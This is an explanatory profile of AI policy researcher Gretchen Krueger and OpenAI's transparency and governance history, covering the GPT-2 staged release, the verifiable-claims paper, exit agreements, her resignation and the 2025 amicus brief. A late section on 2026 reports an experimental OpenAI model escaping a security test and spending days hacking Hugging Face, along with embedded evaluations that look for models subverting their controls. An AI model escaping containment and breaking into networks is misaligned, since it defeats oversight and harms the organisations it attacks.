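# Gretchen Krueger on accountability and transparency at OpenAI

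## Krueger's policy research at OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

Gretchen Krueger is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2019 until she resigned in May 2024. She co-wrote papers there on how developers should release powerful AI models and how outsiders can check developers' claims about their own conduct. After leaving, she publicly called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency, and in 2025 she joined other former employees in opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business.

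According to Gretchen Krueger's profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society, she was a member of OpenAI's Policy Research team. She has also worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and at New York City's Economic Development Corporation. She is now an independent researcher, and the profile describes her as a long-standing critic of the assumption that AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is inevitable. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Krueger co-wrote the two papers discussed below, so they show which positions she put her name to, but not which passages she wrote.

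### OpenAI's structure in those years

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its founding documents commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a charitable purpose that its directors must serve and attorneys general can enforce. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, far more than the $130.5 million that donors had given. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, under the control of the charity's board. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the charity. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members had no vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. This history comes from *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys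 general of California and Delaware. Its signatories opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, but on these points they mostly quote the company's own announcements. In May 2023 Altman, by then chief executive, still listed the same safeguards to Congress and said that OpenAI reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern.

The OpenAI Charter is a 2018 statement of the principles by which the company pursues its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI said it feared a late race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. The clause left OpenAI to judge which rivals counted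 as value-aligned. OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

### The staged release of GPT-2

That prediction had its first real test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI withheld that version, the training code and the dataset, and published a much smaller version.

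OpenAI worried that people would use the model to deceive others cheaply, and it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It was fairly open about the weak points of its decision, writing that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer organisations would have such a model at first, giving the field time to discuss what to do about publication before many more did.

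In May 2019 OpenAI turned this into a policy with two parts. Staged release meant publishing smaller versions of the model first, so that people could study the effects of each version before the next came out. Partnership-based sharing meant giving selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Krueger and many others co-wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report on this experiment, which OpenAI published in August 2019 and revised in November.

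| Date | Version made public | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Sampling code and a technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes; access to the two larger versions for partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The report, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2 text |

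(OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For each step, OpenAI weighed how easily people could get coherent text from a model of a given size, how soon others would replicate it, what use or misuse had already appeared, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI had no formula for combining these factors and said it remained uncertain about several of them.

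The partners' studies were meant to replace some of the guesswork. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. A person generated samples and picked some to show readers, to imitate how a disinformation team might work. In one cohort, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. The 72% therefore reflects a person working with the model, and readers would presumably have found unselected output less credible.

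Cornell researchers then surveyed people on the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI treated the last gain, 0.19 points for twice the parameters, as a reason to release the full version. This seems reasonable given that the 774-million version was already public, but it only compares the release with the one before it. If a developer always reasons this way, a run of small steps can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

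OpenAI had less success with detection, building a classifier that caught about 95% of the text from the largest version, which it judged too low for the classifier to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 articles, 100 of them synthetic, a detector that caught 95% of the synthetic articles and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flags would be false. If both error rates were 0.1%, about nine in ten flags would be correct. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and that fine-tuning a language model (retraining it on new material) lowered a detector's accuracy further.

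On misuse, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, only some discussion of the model's potential for spam and phishing. This is weak reassurance, because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI's forecasts may also have been a poor guide to where to look. After about two years of offering later models to outside developers, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

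The argument about publication has held up better than the technical findings, which are out of date. A 95% detection rate for GPT-2, for example, is not evidence about the models of 2026.

### Publicity, secrecy and research

Some critics of the February decision suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let a few news outlets try the model, and headlines followed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls the charge that the company was hyping a product nobody could inspect. Other critics thought the motive was sincere but the policy was bad for science.

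The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, made the second case in February 2019. It argued that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment, and that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from doing one. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it and then publishes. Synthetic text has no vendor and no fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. On this view, delay could only make things worse, because powerful actors would rebuild the model while the public stayed ignorant of what it could do.

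Hugh Zhang, an editor at an online AI magazine, made a more general argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that the best defence against deceptive ones is to publicise them. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, he thought, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang also thought the published samples were too incoherent for direct misuse, but he later added a correction after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had linked the wrong page of samples. The model's unselected output was much closer to the selected samples than Zhang had supposed. The Cornell results also count against his view that the output was too incoherent to misuse, though not against his claim about public awareness. A reply in The Gradient,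 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI addressed some of these complaints during the release. EFF had asked for access for academics, and from May the company gave it to selected partners. Zhang never got the fixed date he had asked for, but the full model was out within nine months. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, which bears out the critics' point that withholding could not last. Yet Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged release for their own models. According to MIT Technology Review's summary, the August report considered both staged release and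 the research partnerships worth repeating. It is harder to say whether the delay made the release much safer. It did allow time for research on detection, which mostly showed how hard detection was.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, other organisations had already published larger ones. OpenAI wrote that it was finishing its plan anyway to give the field a complete test case, which shows that it cared about the exercise itself. The record does not establish whether anyone was motivated by publicity.

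In March 2025, OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed about why the company had been cautious with GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had then believed AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with more caution than their power warranted. Brundage, who had taken part in the release discussions, rejected this account. He wrote that none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden jump, and that the incremental release foreshadowed the "iterative deployment" OpenAI now favoured. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI is right that practice was part of the aim, but the 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the main point,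 since its reasons concern spam, fake news and publication norms, with no mention of a sudden jump.

By 2025 most of the industry had replaced staged release with testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Restricted access returned in 2026. Anthropic, a rival developer, limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners in April because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, then released a model of the same class with safeguards to the public in June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the US government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

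### Making developers' claims checkable

EFF's complaint about GPT-2 was at bottom that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word. In April 2020 Krueger and 58 co-authors published a long answer to that general problem. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, drew on a workshop held a year earlier, and their author list spans some thirty universities, companies and institutes. Krueger's name stands fifth. The first five authors contributed equally and served as corresponding authors, which matters for reading the paper as evidence of her views: a note on the first page warns that the other authors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and makes an exception for these five. (David Krueger, further down the list, is a different person.)

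By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues thought these useful mainly because a developer that publishes principles accepts a standard by which others may judge it. But principles are non-binding, and it is often unclear what they require in a given case. People outside the company usually cannot tell whether it is following them, and cannot hold it to account when it isn't. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft maker, though even those fail at times, rather than the maker's advertising about safety.

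The authors therefore wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false, which outside evidence could support or refute. They asked for better evidence than was usual, not mathematical proof. They also thought that a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on safety has a reason to skimp too, and that being able to check that its rivals are not skimping would remove some of that pressure.

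The paper proposes ten mechanisms, in three groups.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits |
| | Red team exercises, in which people probe a system as an attacker would | Developers should run them and share methods |
| | Bias and safety bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws | Developers should pilot them |
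| | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers should share more, including through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails, which record how a system was built and used | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| | Interpretability, the study of how a system arrives at its outputs | Developers and funders should support work that helps auditors |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and common measures |
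| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
| | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one lab should measure a single project in great detail |
| | Computing power for academics | Governments should pay for it, so that academics can test industry's claims |

The paper's reasoning is clearest on auditing. Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse. But they can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. GPT-2 is an example, though not one the paper uses. OpenAI claimed that the full model was risky, outsiders could not test the claim without the model, and OpenAI could not release it to everyone without running that risk. An independent auditor could solve this problem. The developer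 gives the auditor secure access to the private material, the auditor checks it against the claim or an outside standard, and the public learns the result without seeing the material. OpenAI's research partners did something similar in 2019, but they worked by agreement with the company and had no fixed standard to audit against.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, although safety-critical industries had frameworks that tie each claim to arguments and evidence. Auditors also need oversight, and they doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. Audits also need funding. One option they discussed is a regulatory market, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to provide the detailed oversight. They insisted that private audits should complement government regulation and never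 replace it. Their recommendation, a task force, was modest.

Sharing incidents across many developers shows what kinds of failures occur, and so which claims are worth testing, whereas an audit tests what one developer says about one system. If a company reports that its system behaved in an unexpected and harmful way, rivals can look for the same fault in theirs, and regulators can ask about it. But the reporting company is embarrassed while its competitors learn from its failure, which is a reason to favour collaborative channels where several developers report together. Competitors who exchange commercially sensitive information through these channels may run into antitrust law.

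Some important claims cannot be verified, and a company could prove everything it says and still hold bad values or ignore the people its systems affect. The authors therefore also considered what gives a developer a reason to behave well. A company can adopt a different legal structure, such as a benefit corporation, or make a legal commitment that changes whom its directors must serve. OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement was one such commitment. Krueger opposed OpenAI's later plan to become a public benefit corporation free of nonprofit control, so the paper's favorable comments about benefit corporations should not be read as support for that plan.

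In a short passage on AI developers' own staff, Brundage and colleagues wrote that employees are often well placed to notice unsafe or unethical practices, provided that they know what the organisation is working on, feel able to raise concerns, and have managers who take those concerns seriously. They cited then-recent revelations about engineering and management at Boeing as a sign that the issue was urgent, and described safe channels for raising such concerns as a foundation for verifying that a company develops AI responsibly.

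## The resignation thread of May 2024

Krueger gave notice at OpenAI on 14 May 2024, four years after the paper on verifiable claims. On 22 May she explained her resignation in a thread on X and wrote about what needed to improve.

Krueger said she heard a few hours after resigning that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving too. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and had led the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He and Leike ran Superalignment, a team that looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. On 17 May Leike published his reasons for leaving, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). The same day Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreements that had kept former staff quiet.

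The press was already reporting on safety researchers quitting OpenAI, and it mostly presented Krueger as another, though her thread only partly fits that story. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) grouped her with Sutskever, Leike, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left earlier.

### What Krueger wrote

In her opening post, Krueger mostly gave thanks. CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency* printed it in full. She wrote that she admired and adored her teammates and felt the stakes of the work she was leaving, and that her manager, Miles Brundage, had given her "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime". Other reports tended to keep only her remark that the decision had not been easy.

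She also wrote that she had decided independently of Sutskever and Leike, that she shared their concerns, and that she had "additional and overlapping concerns" of her own. She then listed seven things that "we" needed to do more to improve. She gave no examples, so one can only say what the terms usually cover at an AI company.

| What she wanted improved | What it ordinarily covers | What she left open |
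|---|---|---|
| Decision-making processes | Who decides, for instance, that a model is ready for release, and what evidence they must see first | Which decisions had gone wrong |
| Accountability | Whether anyone can make the people in charge answer for their decisions | Whether they should answer to the board, regulators or the public |
| Transparency | What the company discloses about its models and its own conduct | Whether she meant disclosure to staff, to outsiders or to both |
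| Documentation | Written records of how staff built, tested and approved a system | Which records were missing or poor |
| Policy enforcement | Whether the company applies the rules it has adopted | Whether she meant rules for customers or rules for OpenAI |
| Care in using "our own technology" | How staff use the company's models in their own work | Which uses were careless |
| Mitigations for impacts on inequality, rights and the environment | Steps to reduce harms such as job losses, discrimination and energy use | Which harms she had in mind, and what to do about them |

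Several of these depend on each other. If staff do not write down why they approved a model, the company cannot disclose the reasons later, and nobody can hold the people who approved it to account.

Krueger's "we" could also mean either OpenAI or the AI industry generally. The phrase "our own technology" suggests OpenAI, which she had just left, but Harrison Dupré (2024), in *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning*, read the thread as a warning about weak oversight across the industry.

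Two other passages got little attention. Krueger praised Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* noted. She also pointed to policy and ethics work that colleagues were continuing at the company, which she evidently still thought worth doing. It included "democratic inputs" (ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave), wider access to the technology, OpenAI's framework for preparing for severe risks, and confidence-building measures (steps rivals take to reduce mistrust). Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reported this as part of an answer to whether anyone remained to push for safety.

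### What she added to Leike's complaints

Leike's posts were angrier. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached what he called a breaking point. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted his statement that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and named security, monitoring, alignment, confidentiality and societal impact among the neglected subjects.

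He was largely asking for resources. His one complaint that others could check was that his team had struggled to get computing power. Goldman listed OpenAI's failure to give Superalignment the computing power it had promised among that month's bad news for Altman. Krueger's thread contains no complaint as specific.

Krueger's list overlaps with Leike's on internal processes and effects on society. She mainly added concerns about how an AI company governs itself: whether it keeps proper records, enforces its policies, discloses what it does and answers for it. These problems could all have persisted even if the Superalignment team had received all the computing power it requested. She also named inequality, rights and the environment, where Leike had used the general phrase "societal impact".

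The two lists conflict somewhat, since Leike wanted more work on confidentiality and Krueger wanted more transparency. Independent auditors of the kind the 2020 paper proposed could serve both aims.

### Her two arguments

Krueger also wrote that such concerns were important to people and communities and that they influence how "aspects of the future can be charted, and by whom". She argued that nobody should misread them as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected".

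Krueger treated warnings about future AI systems and complaints about documentation or enforcement as connected. She seems to have been responding to two ways of dismissing critics: sceptics call the warnings speculative, and the complaints can look narrow by comparison. How a company makes and records decisions now affects who will have a say over more powerful systems later, so even someone who cares only about those systems has a reason to care about the records. This argument is plausible but doesn't help much with priorities, because a company with limited staff and computing power would still have to choose between her seven items and Leike's.

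She also wrote that one way "tech companies in general" can disempower people who try to hold them accountable is to sow division among "those raising concerns or challenging ...". She cared deeply about preventing this. She did not describe how it happens, but a company might, for example, pay for work on one set of problems and dismiss another as a distraction, leaving two groups of critics to compete for attention.

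In Fortune, Goldman wrote that Krueger "suggested the company was sowing divisions" among OpenAI's ethics, safety and governance teams. But Krueger wrote about technology companies in general, and about divisions among critics rather than among teams within one company. She made the point while resigning from OpenAI, so readers could reasonably wonder whether she had OpenAI in mind, but she did not accuse it or cite any incident that would support an accusation.

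Critics can also become divided without a company causing it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written two weeks later about a different group of former staff, predicted that readers would interpret the group's warnings according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. Krueger at least acted consistently with her advice. Fortune reported that in April 2025 she signed the same court brief and open letter as Kokotajlo, whose main worry was how OpenAI would behave around the arrival of AGI.

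### The exit agreements

Krueger's praise for Kokotajlo concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. Since at least 2017, the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. According to Piper's description, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Piper also wrote that anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

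The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or silenced. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes another term that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for all damages OpenAI might incur. It also estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

The practice came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign and talked to Vox. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, then said publicly that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (quoted in The Decoder). He had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise anyone.

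Altman responded on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running record of that week, objects that people will keep quiet because of a threat even if nobody carries it out. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had signed contracts that permitted the practice. His signature makes it harder to accept that he did not know about the provision, though he could have signed without reading every clause.

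OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them unless the obligation was mutual. Former staff compared their emails under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the terms varied. One email released its recipient from the clause, while another stated only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One person found that they were free to criticise the company but still had to keep the agreement confidential, and had to ask permission before mentioning either fact.

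A footnote in the post lists Krueger among the people not subject to this agreement, "either because they didn't sign it or because it wasn't offered to them", without specifying which applied to her. The Decoder's headline therefore seems wrong to include her among former employees whom the gag orders had silenced "until now".

### Why the leavers gave so few specifics

Harrison Dupré called Krueger's warning "cryptic" and commented sarcastically on its lack of detail, "can't imagine why not!" In June, Platformer made a fuller complaint about an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. Platformer found one specific allegation in the accompanying coverage, Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied the allegation.

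The letter's signatories blamed confidentiality agreements, which are separate from the non-disparagement clause, more common, and more important here. A former employee who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* explained that confidentiality already rules out criticism based on anything a person saw inside the company. A ban on disparagement therefore only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information. The same person mentioned softer pressures, such as the fear that a company will make life harder for former colleagues.

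Krueger's confidentiality terms are not public, but if they resembled other people's, they would explain why she described no incidents. They would not explain why she didn't say what good documentation looks like or whom OpenAI should answer to, since neither would have revealed a secret. The 2020 paper had made ten proposals of that kind. Her thread is good evidence that a policy researcher with almost five years at OpenAI thought its basic practices needed work, but only weak evidence about what had gone wrong.

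### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment on Krueger's departure. OpenAI publicly answered better-known critics. Altman and Greg Brockman posted a response to Leike on 18 May. In June a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also set up a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

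OpenAI made its main organisational change less than a week after Krueger's thread, when it formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety and security decisions (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Morris names four directors as members: Altman, Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards. After the full board considered the committee's recommendations, OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted, as far as safety and security allowed.

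OpenAI's announcement touched on some of what Krueger had asked for. The company created a process with a deadline and promised some disclosure. This did less for accountability, because the chief executive would help judge his own company's safety and OpenAI promised to report only the recommendations it accepted, not those the board rejected. OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that it was already training its next frontier model.

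### Transparency and accountability in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of how far OpenAI had moved on transparency and accountability. Krueger did not compare these events with her list herself, and the people involved were not acting on her behalf.

In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test, broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face. On 3 August the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of playing down the breach and giving the public vague answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, to protect staff who engaged in lawful whistleblowing, and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show they were under control.

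OpenAI did not design this form of accountability. The coalition said that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, which many attorneys general can enforce. No court had ruled on the letter's accusations. The request to preserve documents also shows why the record-keeping Krueger wanted is useful, since investigators can only examine what staff wrote down or systems logged.

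David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson thought OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked with more capable models. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care" he believed it needed. He recommended the methods of nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

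Unlike Krueger, Robinson gave an example: OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Although his job was transparency, the example is more relevant to her request that OpenAI take care in using its own technology. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. It also had evidence in its favour, since that same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's safety tests, which showed that at least one internal process could stop a product.

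The work with outside testers is the closest match to what Krueger asked for. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will examine how good the company's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

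The assessors can see much more than outsiders could before. According to the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models, depending on the assessment. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

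Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

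OpenAI's assessors do not claim to have the access Altman offered. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December, so it could not yet have produced results. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on those requests and can ask for redactions.

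The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the directors better information than management alone would, but OpenAI still answers mostly to its own board. The public will see less, because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that hacked Hugging Face was experimental. If Transluce found a dangerous flaw in a model like that, it could tell the committee but would have to leave the result out of its public report.

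## The former employees' court brief of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, almost a year after Krueger resigned, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal judge in California to accept an amicus brief from her and eleven other former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or argument. The twelve supported Musk's attempt to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI.

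### Musk's lawsuit and the restructuring plan

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). When he first sued, he owned a competitor, xAI, which he founded in 2023. He accused Altman and Brockman of promising him a charity and then building a business to enrich themselves, which they denied.

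In December 2024, while the case was under way, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This corporation would have full operational control, and the nonprofit would keep shares in it and run charitable projects separately. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round.

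Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the change until a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she refused on 4 March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win. But she offered an early trial, citing the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", as quoted by Courthouse News. A jury trial was then set for spring 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner and a co-defendant, asked her to dismiss the case. The former employees filed their brief to oppose dismissal, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

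### What the twelve argued

The other eleven were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) wrote that most of the twelve had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy, and listed Krueger without a title. Lessig's filing described the group as people who had helped shape OpenAI's mission and structure. As with her papers, Krueger's name on the brief shows that she endorsed its argument but doesn't establish that she drafted it.

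The former employees mainly argued that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to the brief as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. They based this partly on hearing executives repeatedly tell staff that the structure was essential to the mission. Executives had also used the structure to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they expected nonprofit oversight to keep development ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

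The most specific evidence in press accounts is a staff meeting in late 2020, where Altman reportedly told employees that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were critical to putting safety and broad benefits to society ahead of short-term financial gain. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) gives the fullest account. The twelve former employees also cited internal documents and Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he said that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

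The testimony is public, so anyone can check it. It also makes the account of the 2020 meeting more believable, since Altman would have been telling his staff much the same thing he later told Congress. But neither statement establishes whether OpenAI had promised never to change its structure. A chief executive can sincerely call a structure critical in 2020 and conclude four years later that the company cannot raise enough money under it. The twelve needed something stronger than a description of the structure, so they relied on the Charter, which they treated as a set of commitments that OpenAI still had to keep. They argued that people had taken jobs and given money because of those commitments, and that dropping them would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

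The twelve also argued that honouring the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment could cost shareholders most of what they hoped to earn. A board bound to a charitable purpose can accept such a loss, but they thought that shareholders in control of the business would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". OpenAI could then, in their view, no longer credibly make the promise, even if the Charter's text stayed the same. The twelve warned as well that the benefits of powerful AI could end up concentrated among shareholders.

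This seems right about the direction of the incentives, but it is less clear how much protection the old structure gave. OpenAI had always decided which rivals counted as safety-conscious, so its leaders could have avoided the commitment without any restructuring. And when the nonprofit's board used its most important power and removed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. The twelve could fairly reply that the board still had the legal power to try again, which a minority shareholder would not have. But the brief is more convincing as an argument against giving up a safeguard than as evidence that it worked well.

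### Markov's statement about Altman

Much of the press coverage led instead with a three-page declaration attached to the brief by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Markov wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about OpenAI's exit agreements, citing documents that Altman had signed but denied knowing about. He inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters too, including the company's commitment to its Charter, which Markov had come to see as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

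These were one man's conclusions, and Krueger's name on the brief is not a reason to attribute them to her. Even if Altman's denial was false, that is only weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders never meant the Charter seriously.

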